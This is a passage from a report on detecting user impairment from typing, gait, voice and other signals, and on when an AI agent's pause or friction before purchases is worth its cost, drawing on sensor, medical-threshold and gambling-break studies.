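### Typing, touch and reaction tests

Of the physical signs of intoxication, typing is the closest to an agent's normal work. *Alcohol Use Disorder in the Age of Technology*, a review of wearable sensors, lists typing speed and number of errors among the signs researchers use to infer intoxication. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study of 30 young adults with a history of hazardous drinking. Heavy drinking was associated with how often participants pressed keys and how long they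 kept the screen on.

That association doesn't show that clumsy typing is a sign of drunkenness. People may press more or fewer keys on a night out because they are arranging to meet friends or talking to the people beside them. The study also relied on self-reported drinking.

An agent that receives only the finished message misses much of the evidence of intoxication, such as typing speed and deleted mistakes, which the app could capture only by recording each key press. Autocorrect hides many errors, and users who dictate make no typing errors. Sober users also make more errors when they have a cracked screen, cold fingers or a child pulling at their arm.

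A reaction test measures performance more directly. Thornton and colleagues describe an experiment with *Spiral*, an iPhone test of coordination, and three computer tests of coordination and thinking. At a BAC of about 0.1%, people did worse on all four tests than when sober. At about 0.06%, they were less accurate on the computer tests but not significantly worse on the iPhone test. A phone test can therefore miss impairment that a more demanding test would find.

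Like the sums in Mail Goggles, such tests require the user to cooperate. A sober user who wants to pay a bill will resent having to trace a spiral first. An agent could give the test only when another cue has already suggested intoxication, so that fewer people would have to take it.

### Voice and the wording of messages

An agent that takes spoken instructions could listen for slurring. *Voice Stress Analysis*, a review, found only five studies of how alcohol affects speech. These generally found slower, less fluent speech with more errors and omissions. The evidence on pitch is mixed. One study found no significant effect on average pitch at moderate or high doses, while another, of 11 men, found that pitch varied more after drinking. Combining pitch with a measure of noise in the voice gave nearly perfect detection in the same men, but a sample that small can't show how the method would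 work on women, people with a stammer or speakers of other languages.

The review also describes an analysis of recordings of the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989. He spoke more slowly and made more errors in the hour before and the hour after the accident than he had 33 hours before it. These changes are consistent with intoxication but are weak evidence for a detector, because a jury acquitted him of operating the ship while drunk, and stress or lack of sleep might also have affected his speech.

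Wording would be the easiest cue for a text-based agent to use, but there is very little research on it. Nassi and colleagues mention one project that trained software to identify tweets people had written while drunk. The project didn't check its results against a police-standard breath test. People who tweet while drunk may mention the drinking, which would make their tweets easier to identify than a short instruction to an agent.

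### Accuracy in ordinary use

Detectors tend to do worse when people carry their phones as they please and drink what they like. In one field study described by Thornton and colleagues, 241 people used an app on ten weekend nights and reported their own drinks. The most useful sensor data distinguished drinking nights from other nights with only about 75% accuracy. AlcoGait, an app that sorted people into three groups by the number of drinks they had reported, was right 56% of the time on its training data and 70% of the time on new data. Nassi and colleagues point out that the number of drinks is itself a poor measure, since two drinks make some people drunk and not others.

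The accelerometer's readings depend on where people carry the phone. In the hospital corridor, everyone wore it in the same place on the waist, but outside it might be in a hand, a coat or a bag. Data also goes missing when phones run out of battery or their owners turn sensors off. Bae and colleagues excluded 414 of the 1,168 drinking and non-drinking events in their study, mostly because of missing location and other sensor data. A live agent would have to decide what to do in those cases, and it couldn't treat missing data as a sign of drunkenness or sobriety.

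Small and unusual samples are another problem. Dumas and colleagues found that half of the 65 phone-sensing studies in their review had 52 participants or fewer. Bae and colleagues studied only people in their early twenties who already drank heavily. A model trained on their data has learned little about a 60-year-old who drinks two glasses of wine with dinner, walks more slowly than a student and rarely goes to bars.

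Tiredness, stress and injuries can make a sober person walk as if drunk. Uche and colleagues had not yet tested their network on people whose normal gait resembles an intoxicated one. A detector that used general norms might raise an alarm every day for someone with a neurological condition that affects balance. A personal baseline would help if the disability was stable, but not when symptoms got worse or after an ankle sprain.

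Mistaking tiredness for drunkenness might do little harm if the agent is only deciding whether to suggest waiting until morning, since both can affect a decision. It is worse to mistake a sprained ankle for drunkenness, because the injury has no bearing on whether the user should buy a guitar.

### Drinking and impaired judgement

A breath test shows that someone has drunk alcohol, but an agent needs to know whether they can still make a sensible decision. None of the gait or prediction studies measured this, for example by comparing what people chose to buy while drunk with what they wanted when sober. An experienced drinker may walk steadily but spend recklessly, and someone who sways after two drinks may still know that they want to renew their car insurance.

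People's own assessments of whether they are drunk aren't fully reliable either. A driver-safety programme called DADSS has developed a breath sensor for cars. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* reports that in laboratory tests, volunteers above 0.08% often didn't realise they were over the limit and said they would feel comfortable driving. An agent that asked "Have you had too much to drink?" would get some sincere but wrong answers. The finding concerns driving, though, and someone who misjudges their fitness to drive can still be right that they should order a taxi.

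The request matters as much as the user's blood alcohol concentration. A drunk user who asks for a taxi, cancels an early meeting or messages a friend for help is making a good decision, and an agent that slowed down every request would get in the way.

Far less is known about other drugs. Only seven of the 65 studies in the review by Dumas and colleagues concerned substance use, and only three of those covered cannabis or opioids. The cannabis study followed 57 adults for 30 days. They travelled less and changed activity less often when they reported feeling high, but a sober person could show the same pattern during a quiet evening at home. One opioid study used location to predict cravings. The other used a phone as short-range sonar to detect the slowed breathing of an overdose, and its tests included simulated overdoses in an operating room. This method might save a life, but it detects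 an emergency that calls for an ambulance rather than a delay before a purchase.

A system can also mistake the effects of prescription medicine for intoxication. A new painkiller might make a user drowsy or slow their typing, and if the user needs to order the next supply that evening, the system could delay the order.

### Uber's patent application

In December 2016, Uber filed a patent application for a system that would combine several of these cues. Axios' *Uber researches AI system to detect users in "unusual state"* described the application after its publication in June 2018. The system would learn how each customer normally used the app, including how accurately they typed, how fast they walked and at what angle they held the phone, then compare new ride requests with that baseline. Repeated typing errors or slow responses to prompts could suggest that something was wrong.

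The response would depend on how impaired the customer seemed. In a mild case, the system might tell the driver to expect a tipsy passenger or recommend a well-lit pickup spot. In a more serious one, Uber might offer the ride only to certain drivers, exclude the customer from shared rides or refuse the ride. These are levels of state-contingent friction, and the mildest, the well-lit pickup, could also help a sober person.

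The application does not precisely define an "unusual state", though drunkenness is the obvious candidate. Comparing someone with a baseline shows only that their behaviour has changed. A sober customer carrying a suitcase in the rain may type with one thumb, walk slowly and hold the phone at an odd angle. If a customer always books rides after drinking, the system could fail to detect that they are drunk because their drunken behaviour would be part of the baseline.

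Uber's spokesperson told Axios that the company files patent applications on many ideas, but "not all of them actually become products or features". An application describes what a system might do without showing that it works, so the detector's accuracy is unknown.

Privacy International's *Uber patent proposes AI method for identifying drunk riders* reports critics' warnings that Uber's proposed system might deter drunk people from booking a ride and make them more likely to drive. Telling a driver that a passenger is drunk would also put the passenger at risk if the driver had bad intentions. Carefully matching drunk passengers with trained drivers could reduce that risk, but refusing them a ride would leave them on the street. The safest system is probably one that makes it easier for drunk people to get a ride home.

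### Impairment detection in new cars

In 2021 the US Congress required new passenger cars to include technology that detects drunk or impaired drivers and prevents or limits driving. The detection must be passive, so the driver shouldn't have to blow into a tube. A car could meet the requirement by monitoring how the person drives, measuring their blood alcohol concentration (BAC), or both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, was supposed to issue a final rule by 15 November 2024.

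It missed that deadline. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the House voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against defunding the requirement. In April, Representative Chip Roy proposed repealing it through an amendment to a surveillance bill, according to Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026). In October, Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reported that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule.

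NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, found no car in production that could passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration was at or above 0.08%. DADSS, a programme NHTSA runs with a non-profit organisation, is developing breath and touch sensors, but they were not ready for cars sold to the public. Many cars already have cameras that monitor the driver, but NHTSA found that most of these systems are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA said it was hard to tell one kind of impairment from another, and it excluded drugged driving because the technology was too immature.

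The regulator also has to decide what the car should do after detecting impairment. Refusing to start is fairly simple, but stopping a moving car in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the law is meant to prevent. An AI agent usually faces an easier decision because it can hold a payment before it goes out. But an agent that stopped halfway through booking a trip might leave the user with a flight and no hotel.

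False alarms are the main objection of the regulator, NHTSA, which says that detectors still have an "unacceptably high" error rate around the legal limit, where Uche and colleagues' gait network also performed poorly. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA estimates that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors, counting both sober drivers the car stops and drunk drivers it misses. That estimate looks low unless the system checks only some trips, because one error per thousand trips would be 227 million a year.

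The carmakers' trade association made a similar argument to NHTSA in 2024, saying that a false alarm on one trip in 10,000 could cause problems for thousands of sober drivers every day. At 227 billion trips a year, that rate would produce about 62,000 false alarms a day. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one for every 1,800 trips. A detector that stopped sober drivers on one trip in a thousand would therefore stop more sober drivers than drunk ones.

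## How accurate a signal must be before a pause is worth it

A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. A car that refuses to start because of a false alarm may strand a sober driver, but an AI agent that pauses by mistake may only delay the user by a few seconds and cause some irritation. One hypothetical example is enough to compare that delay and irritation with the losses a pause prevents.

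### One million requests

Suppose an agent receives 1,000,000 requests to buy something, and 1% of them (10,000) come from impaired users. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, like the one in the earlier example of drunk users. The detector raises 8,000 correct alarms and 99,000 false ones, so about 7.5% of its 107,000 alarms are correct (its precision). It misses the other 2,000 requests from impaired users, which make up about 0.22% of the 893,000 requests it doesn't flag.

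The 1% base rate is a guess, but a plausible one. NHTSA's *National Roadside Survey of Alcohol and Drug Use by Drivers* (2015) found that about 1.5% of American drivers on weekend nights were at or above the legal limit, and 8.3% had some measurable alcohol in their system. With the same detector, a base rate of 1.5% would give a precision of 11%, and a base rate of 8.3% would give 42%. Precision therefore depends heavily on what the developer counts as impairment. The survey also left out people drinking at home, who may be more likely than drivers to be shopping.

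The accuracy assumed in the invented example is more generous. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* describes a model that predicted suicidal behaviour among people with multiple sclerosis from their health records. The base rate was 0.7%, and at a specificity of 90% the model's sensitivity was only 37%. Of the 770 people it flagged, 19 (2.5%) later showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 33 (0.49%) of the 6,790 it didn't flag. The flagged group's risk was about five times the unflagged group's, whereas in the invented example it was 33 times. The model's AUC was 0.77, slightly better than those of the gambling models.

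### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that a user is impaired, given everything the agent knows. L is the loss if an impaired user goes ahead, and e is the chance that a pause averts it. The cost of the pause is c, which every paused user pays, impaired or not. On average a pause saves p × e × L, so the agent should pause when

p × e × L > c, which is the same as p > c / (e × L).

Suppose a pause averts one loss in five (e = 0.2) and costs the user £0.50 in time and annoyance. The threshold for p is then £2.50 divided by the loss. The table shows the total gain or loss from each policy over the million requests, compared with pausing nobody.

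| Loss (L) | Threshold for p | Pause flagged users | Pause everyone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 25% | −£37,500 | −£480,000 | Pause nobody |
| £100 | 2.5% | +£106,500 | −£300,000 | Pause flagged users |
| £5,000 | 0.05% | +£7,946,500 | +£9,500,000 | Pause everyone |

If each loss is £100, pausing the flagged users costs £53,500 and averts 1,600 losses worth £160,000, even though more than nine in ten of the pauses are unnecessary. If each loss is £5,000, it is worth pausing the unflagged users too, even though their risk is only 0.22%. This costs another £446,500 but averts 400 more losses, worth £2 million.

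Medical researchers use the same rule to decide when to treat. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold at C / (C + B), where C is the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it and B is the net benefit of treating someone who does. In its example of suspected ovarian cancer, the benefit is 16 times the cost, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. For the agent, C is c and B is eL − c, so the threshold is again c/(eL). At a loss of £100, a correct pause is worth £19.50 after its own cost, which is 39 times the cost of a needless one, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%.

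Users would probably struggle to quantify how much a needless pause irritates them. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking instead how many false positives people would tolerate for one true positive. During set-up, an agent could ask how many needless pauses the user would accept for one that was needed.

Very low precision can be enough when the potential loss is grave. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports an economic analysis of suicide prediction in American primary care. A safety plan with telephone calls was cost-effective at a precision of 0.8% for suicide attempts and 0.07% for deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7% and 0.2%.

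European payment law has a similar rule. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* lets payment companies skip an extra identity check when a payment looks low-risk and their fraud rate is low enough. The European Banking Authority explains that the maximum fraud rate was 0.13% for card payments up to €100 and 0.06% for those up to €250. At those rates, the expected loss is almost the same for a €100 payment (13 cents) as for a €250 payment (15 cents). But the fraud rate covers all of a company's card payments, whereas an agent needs a probability for the specific request.

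That probability also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of requests with a stated risk of 10% come from impaired users. If only 3% did, an agent would wrongly pause those users over a £50 loss, for which the threshold is 5%. Neither an anger rating of 7 out of 10 nor a high AUC provides a calibrated probability.

### When detection changes the decision

The detector affects what the agent should do only if the threshold lies between the risk for unflagged users, 0.22%, and the risk for flagged users, 7.5%. In this example, that means losses between roughly £33 and £1,100. The agent should pause nobody if the loss is smaller and everyone if it is larger. The detector is most useful when the loss is £250, where an agent without it would do equally well to pause everyone or nobody, and using it gains £346,500.

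In an example from a National Academies chapter on medical tests, an abnormal exercise test puts the probability of disease at 98%, and a normal one still leaves it at 76%. If the doctor would treat the patient in both cases, the test is pointless because it wouldn't change the decision.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to information an AI agent has stored. A delivery address saved 60 days ago may be good enough for routine documents, but the agent should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The system in the paper checks a stored fact only if the answer could change what the agent does. In simulated tasks, it spent about a third less effort on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. The study was about out-of-date records, not impaired users, but an agent could save effort in the same way. It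 could skip assessing the user's state before a £5 purchase that it would allow anyway, or a £5,000 transfer that it would confirm anyway.

To compare policies, medical researchers often calculate net benefit, which *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* defines as

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. A classifier adds value only if it beats both treating everyone and treating nobody. With a threshold of 2.5%, the agent's detector has a net benefit of about 0.0055, compared with −0.015 for pausing everyone and 0 for pausing nobody.

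A weaker detector is useful over a narrower range of losses. With the accuracy and base rate of the multiple sclerosis model, and the same e and c, that range would shrink to about £100 to £510. Lowering the cost of a pause moves the whole range down. With the stronger detector and a pause that cost 5p instead of 50p, detection would matter only for losses between about £3 and £110, and the agent should pause everyone for larger losses. Making pauses less annoying can therefore remove the need for detection.

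*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot can act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and 24% at a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

A developer could spend money on improving the detector or on pausing more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied this choice using a mathematical model and records of German jobseekers. Over a wide range of conditions, screening slightly more people found more of those in need than a similar-sized improvement in prediction did. But they assumed that false positives do no harm, so the result applies to an agent only if its pauses do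 users very little harm.

For small purchases, reducing false alarms helps more than finding more of the impaired users, but for large purchases the reverse is true. Raising the specificity from 90% to 95% would save £24,750 in needless pauses, whatever the size of the loss. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 85% would gain £9,750 if the loss is £100, and £99,750 if it is £1,000.

### Estimating L, e and c

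The loss, L, is usually smaller than the purchase price. If the user can return a guitar, L may be little more than the postage and the trouble of sending it back. L is also an average over everything impaired users ask for, including sensible purchases such as taxis. If a quarter of their requests lead to a £100 loss and the rest do no harm, L is £25. That is below the £33 needed to justify a pause, so the agent shouldn't pause even the users it flags.

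The assumed e of 0.2 is close to the 17% of offensive replies that Twitter's prompt led people to cancel or soften, though a cancelled reply isn't necessarily a loss averted. People may also differ in how much a pause helps them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analysed an experiment with reminders to renew student financial aid. Sending reminders to the half of students least likely to renew on their own would have raised renewals only from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the possible gain and less than if the same number of students had been chosen at random. The students at greatest risk may have faced obstacles that a reminder couldn't remove. Similarly, the drunkest users might click straight through a pause, so an agent that looked only for the highest p could choose people with a low e.

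The drawbacks of pausing probably grow with repetition. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns that many false positives can cause alarm fatigue among clinicians, and Twitter's users also paid less attention to the prompt after the first time. But some pauses also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Weitekamp and colleagues (2025) used a model of expected time to decide where an agent should ask for confirmation during a long task. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred it. These checks caught the agent's mistakes, so a pause that shows users what the agent is about to buy may be useful even to sober users.

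### Combining signals

The usual way to combine signals is to work in odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of impaired users who show it divided by the share of other users who do. For the detector, this is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the original odds by the likelihood ratio gives 8 to 99, or a 7.5% chance that the user is impaired.

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that raising a 1% risk to 10%, 25% or 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99, respectively. They note that researchers rarely observe ratios that large. The agent's detector has a likelihood ratio of 8, well short of the 33 needed to reach the 25% risk that would justify a pause over a £10 loss.

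If the agent also counts typing errors, and half of impaired users make unusually many compared with a tenth of others, this second signal has a likelihood ratio of 5. If it is independent of the detector, 4,000 of the 8,000 correctly flagged users will show it, along with 9,900 of the 99,000 wrongly flagged ones. About 29% of users with both signals (4,000 of 13,900) are therefore impaired. Multiplying the detector's odds of 8 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives the same result, as odds of 40 to 99.

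Pausing those users is now worthwhile even at £10, though the gain across the million requests is only £1,050. At £100, requiring both signals would be a mistake, because flagged users with ordinary typing still have a 4.3% risk, above the 2.5% threshold. Leaving them out would cut the gain from £106,500 to £73,050.

The typing signal would add no information if the detector already relied on the same typing errors, so that all 107,000 flagged users showed them. Counting the errors again would leave the risk at 7.5%.

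Most pairs of signals probably lie in between. A late hour may both trigger the detector and make a sober user tired and clumsy. If 30% of the wrongly flagged users made many typing errors, instead of 10%, the risk among users with both signals would be only about 12%. An agent that assumed the signals were independent would still calculate 29% and pause £10 purchases that it should leave alone. Likewise, according to *Predictor characteristics necessary for building a clinically useful risk prediction model*, overlapping signals may have to be stronger or more common than independent ones to give the same performance.

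Some signals require effort from the user, such as solving the sums in Mail Goggles. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for deciding when to run a test. A doctor should do nothing when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above the upper one, and test only in between. An agent could likewise reserve the sums for requests where the answers might change its decision.

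### The missing ground truth

To measure either a signal's sensitivity or how far two signals overlap, a developer has to know which users were impaired. Researchers can use a breath test for alcohol, but no equivalent test exists for a sudden urge, and a company can't give its customers breath tests. It has to use a proxy, such as later regret, returned goods or self-exclusion.

Regret is closest to what the developer wants to know, but people have to report it, and by the next day they may misjudge the state they were in. Returns are easier to count, but most have nothing to do with impairment. Suppose impaired users return 30% of what they buy and other users return 8%, mainly because of the wrong size or a fault. The million requests would produce 82,200 returns, and only 3,000 of them (under 4%) would come from impaired users. A model trained on returns would therefore mostly learn to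 predict sizing problems and faults. It would also miss customers who regret a purchase but are too ashamed to send it back, as many respondents to Money and Mental Health's survey were.

Self-exclusion, which many gambling models predict, is also a loose proxy. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 customers who had excluded themselves from the betting site Unibet for six months. About 19% had been active on the site for less than 24 hours, and half excluded themselves within a week. They also spent much less than the 141 customers who closed their accounts because of a gambling addiction. Some may have been addicted and gambled mainly elsewhere, but the paper also cites a study in which 26% of people who self-excluded did so because they were annoyed with the operator.

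Even with a good label, impaired cases are scarce. Fanshawe and Fazel give a rule of thumb of at least ten cases for each risk factor a model examines. By that rule, a detector with 30 signals would need at least 300 confirmed impaired requests. At a base rate of 1%, the developer would have to label about 30,000 requests to find that many.

Once the agent starts to pause people, its records become harder to interpret, because nobody finds out whether a flagged user who abandons a purchase would have regretted it. The company could solve this by letting a random share of flagged requests through without a pause and comparing later losses in the two groups. The difference in average loss would estimate p × e × L, so the company could apply the rule without learning who was impaired. In the example, a pause would reduce the share of flagged requests that end in a £100 loss from about 7.5% to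 6%. Detecting that reduction reliably would take roughly 4,400 requests in each group, and more if the company couldn't observe every loss.

### Unequal errors

A detector with an overall specificity of 90% can be much less accurate for some users. Suppose 5% of requests come from people whom it often misjudges, such as night workers and people with a tremor, and its specificity for them is only 50%. If its specificity is about 92% for everyone else, there are still 99,000 false alarms in total, but a quarter of them affect this small group. Sober users in the group would face a needless pause on half of their requests, compared with one in 13 for other sober users.

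An alarm is also weaker evidence of impairment in this group. If 1% of their requests are impaired, the same share as among other users, the detector correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 24,750, a precision of 1.6%. That is below the 2.5% threshold for a £100 loss, so the agent shouldn't pause these users when they are flagged, even though pausing other flagged users is worthwhile. You can't see this difference from the single figure of 7.5%.

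Real detectors make errors of this kind. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) used two weeks of phone data on location, sleep and screen use to predict symptoms of depression in 650 Americans. The overall AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. When the researchers compared relatively healthy unemployed people with depressed people from other groups, the model gave the healthy person the lower risk only 38% of the time. For people with family incomes under $20,000, the figure was 42%. The model also tended to underestimate depression among people with jobs. Adler and colleagues attribute such errors to the same behaviour meaning different things for different people. For instance, someone without a job has less reason to leave home, whatever their mood.

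Typing has the same problem. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* found that younger people typed faster and more often, especially late in the evening. A detector trained on students' typing might therefore classify a sober 70-year-old as impaired.

Psychiatric treatment can also cause symptoms that look like impairment. According to *Lithium side effects and toxicity*, about a quarter of people who take lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, develop a tremor, mainly in the hands. The tremor is most noticeable during tasks such as writing, so it may well cause typing errors. The illness can affect typing too. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* describes research that linked frequent use of the backspace key to mania and frequent autocorrection to depression. A jump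 in deletions might therefore be a useful warning of a manic episode in one user and a side effect of treatment in another. Using the diagnosis itself as a signal would be worse, because it would raise the person's score even on the many days when they are well.

### What a personal baseline repairs and costs

*The Role of Remote Monitoring in Evaluating Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis* divides a person's typing into a constant part, which is specific to the person, and a variable part, which depends on their psychological state. A personal baseline is meant to subtract the constant part.

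Suppose one user makes an average of 2 typing errors per 100 characters when sober, with a standard deviation of 1. Another user, who has a tremor, averages 8, with a standard deviation of 4. A cut-off of 3.3 errors would flag the first user on about 10% of sober evenings and the second on 88%. The agent could instead set each user's cut-off at the level they exceed on 10% of their own sober evenings. The second user's cut-off would then rise to about 13 errors, and specificity would be 90% for both users.

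The baseline doesn't make the detector equally sensitive for both users, though. If drinking adds 4 errors per 100 characters, the first user will average 6 and exceed the cut-off of 3.3 almost every time. The second will average 12 and exceed the cut-off of 13 on only about 39% of drunken evenings. The baseline prevents most of the second user's false alarms, but the detector also misses more than half of that user's drunken evenings. To catch more of them, the agent would have to lower the cut-off and interrupt more sober evenings.

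The agent also needs time to learn the cut-off. In 20 sober evenings, a user will exceed it only about twice, so early estimates will be rough. The agent usually won't know which evenings were sober, and if it includes drunken ones, it will set the cut-off too high. Until it has enough history, it could use a general cut-off, which works worst for unusual users, or rely on uniform friction for larger sums.

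Even a well-measured baseline goes out of date. *Keystroke Dynamics Patterns While Writing Positive and Negative Opinions* points out that behavioural measures such as typing aren't stable over time, which makes systems that rely on them less accurate. Tremor caused by lithium typically begins early in treatment, so a baseline from the previous month would produce repeated false alarms just as the user was getting help. The agent could let users reset the baseline without giving a reason, though someone in a manic episode could use the reset to stop the pauses.

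## What a pause can consist of, and whether it works

For simplicity, we assumed that a pause costs the user 50p and averts one loss in five, but both figures depend on which of many kinds of pause the agent chooses. A question takes only a second to answer, but the user can ignore it just as quickly. Holding an order until morning gives a drunk user time to sober up, but is a real nuisance for a sober one.

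### From a question to a refusal

The table lists seven forms of friction, roughly from weakest to strongest, for the user who asks for a $900 guitar at 1:40 a.m.

| Form | What the agent does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks "Do you want to buy this now?" | The user says yes out of habit |
| Summary to confirm | Shows the model, price, delivery date and return terms | The user knows exactly what they are buying and will regret it anyway |
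| Short delay | Waits ten minutes before ordering | The state lasts for hours, as drunkenness does |
| Hold until morning | Asks again at 9 a.m. | The state lasts for weeks, as mania can |
| Spending cap | Buys nothing that takes the week's total above $300 | The user makes many small purchases, or has a real emergency |
| Second person's approval | Sends the request to a partner or friend | The friend is asleep, or uses the role to control the user |
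| Refusal | Declines to buy the guitar | The user opens the shop's website |

This ranking is approximate. For example, a summary is more useful than an overnight delay for a user who has picked the left-handed model by mistake.

The forms of pause also work in different ways. A summary may show the user something they had overlooked. A delay gives a visceral factor time to subside, though it may not subside if the user spends the ten minutes looking at pictures of the guitar. A cap doesn't rely on the user's judgement that night. People can also choose a cap, an approver or a set of closing hours while they are calm, as users of the Shopper Stopper did, and then the agent doesn't need to detect their state.

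Stronger friction tends to change behaviour more, but people put up with it less. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, cites a review in which strong lockouts reduced phone use more than notifications did, although users often found the lockouts frustrating. According to *Gradual Interventions*, people frequently dismiss timers, turn off reminders or abandon lockout apps that feel too controlling. A mild prompt may therefore achieve more than a lockout if people keep using it for much longer.

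A randomised trial gives some support to self-set limits. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes Wellspent, an app in which people choose a time limit for their problem apps and see a full-screen prompt when they reach it. People who had Wellspent spent less time on their most problematic social media apps than the control group, but their belief in their ability to cope did not improve significantly. The prompt only encouraged them to stop, so the trial may understate the effect of a firm cap.

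### Pauses that need an agent

An agent can do most of the work and pause only before the step that commits the user. For the guitar, it could check the stock, fill in the address, look for a discount code and leave the order one tap from completion. A sober user then loses very little by waiting. But the purchase is also easier to finish the next day than if the user had to start again, so some impulse purchases that would have been abandoned overnight may go through.

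When a task has several steps, the agent can do the reversible ones first. It might book a refundable hotel room tonight and leave the non-refundable flight until morning. If a user demands a resignation letter, the agent could save a draft and propose a time for the user to talk to their manager. This avoids leaving the user stranded by a half-finished booking, but the agent has to understand the terms, because free cancellation is not much use if it ends at midnight, before the user decides in the morning.

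The agent could also give the user time to undo an order. It can tell the user that it is handling the order but wait an hour before sending it to the shop, much as Gmail's Undo Send held each message for five seconds. Or it can place the order at once and cancel it on request, which works only if the seller allows cancellation. Waiting guarantees that the user can cancel during that hour, but the item may sell out in the meantime.

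An undo window and an overnight hold may last equally long and still have very different effects, because they differ in what happens if the user does nothing. If the user falls asleep, a hold prevents the guitar purchase until they confirm it, while an undo window lets it go through. The window is easier for sober users, who don't have to do anything, but an impaired user has to act to cancel. Keeping the window open until noon would at least give that user a chance to cancel once sober.

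### Purchases that people abandon, postpone or make elsewhere

The number of orders left unconfirmed can overstate how well a pause works. Suppose an agent holds 100 late-night orders until morning, and the users never confirm 40 of them. If 15 of those users bought the same thing on a shop's own website that night, and another 10 would have changed their minds anyway, the hold stopped only 15 purchases, some of which would have been good ones.

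Shoppers often abandon purchases for ordinary reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Friction Improve Your Customers' Experiences?* reports that customers worldwide abandoned an average of 71.7% of online shopping carts over a year, even though the shops had worked hard to remove friction. Comparing paused requests with unpaused ones would account for this, but the developer would also have to check for purchases made elsewhere, which the agent's own records would miss.

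Whether delaying an action counts as success depends on the harm the pause is meant to prevent. If a user who wanted to buy a guitar at 2 a.m. still wants it at 9 a.m. and buys it, the pause has worked, because they made the decision in a calmer state. But if a gambler waits until 9 a.m. to deposit the same €200 he would have deposited at 2 a.m., the pause has probably only delayed the loss.

### Six seconds before opening an app

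The best-known field evidence on brief friction comes from one sec, an app that people install to use other apps less. When a user tries to open Instagram, for example, one sec shows a message encouraging them to reconsider, makes them wait a few seconds and gives them the option not to continue.

In a six-week field experiment with 280 users, people gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Counting both effects, the researchers reported a 57% fall in app openings. As with the Shopper Stopper, though, the people who installed the tool may have been about to cut down anyway.

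The researchers then tested the three ingredients separately in an online experiment with 500 people who chose whether to watch social media clips. Giving people an option to dismiss the clip had the largest effect, making them wait had some effect, and showing them a message to encourage deliberation had none. This suggests that a clear "Not now" button may work better for an agent than a paragraph about the risks of shopping at night.

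*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) covers more people over a longer time than the earlier study. It analyses 1.3 million attempts to open apps by 1,039 people who had used one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. Most kept the default wait of six seconds for at least one app. Users gave up the attempt in 33% of cases, close to the earlier figure.

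A third is a striking result for a six-second pause, but it is a share of attempts, and people try to open Instagram many times a day. The median gap between one use and the next was 12 minutes, so someone who turned back could easily be in the app a quarter of an hour later. Some people had also learned to get round earlier restrictions. One recalled that when they set screen-time limits or deleted apps, they "used my browser" to reach social media or shopping. Only 0.3% of the attempts involved shopping apps, so the data provide little evidence about purchases.

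### Forced breaks on gambling sites

Gambling studies measure money as well as clicks, and they test much longer pauses. The weakest interventions, such as pop-up messages, have very little effect. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes an earlier study of a message that appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row. Fewer than 1% of players stopped when they saw it. More than twice as many stopped when a redesigned message told them how they compared with other players and recommended setting a limit, but this was still under 2% of players.

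In their own study, Auer and Griffiths examined a rule that the gambling company Skillonnet introduced on 20 August 2021. It blocked British customers from playing or depositing for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. The researchers compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after it, using 2,994 occasions on which a customer had reached ten deposits.

| After the tenth deposit | Before the rule | With the 60-minute break |
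|---|---|---|
| Deposited again the same day | 73% | 32% |
| Bet again the same day | 99.9% | 55% |
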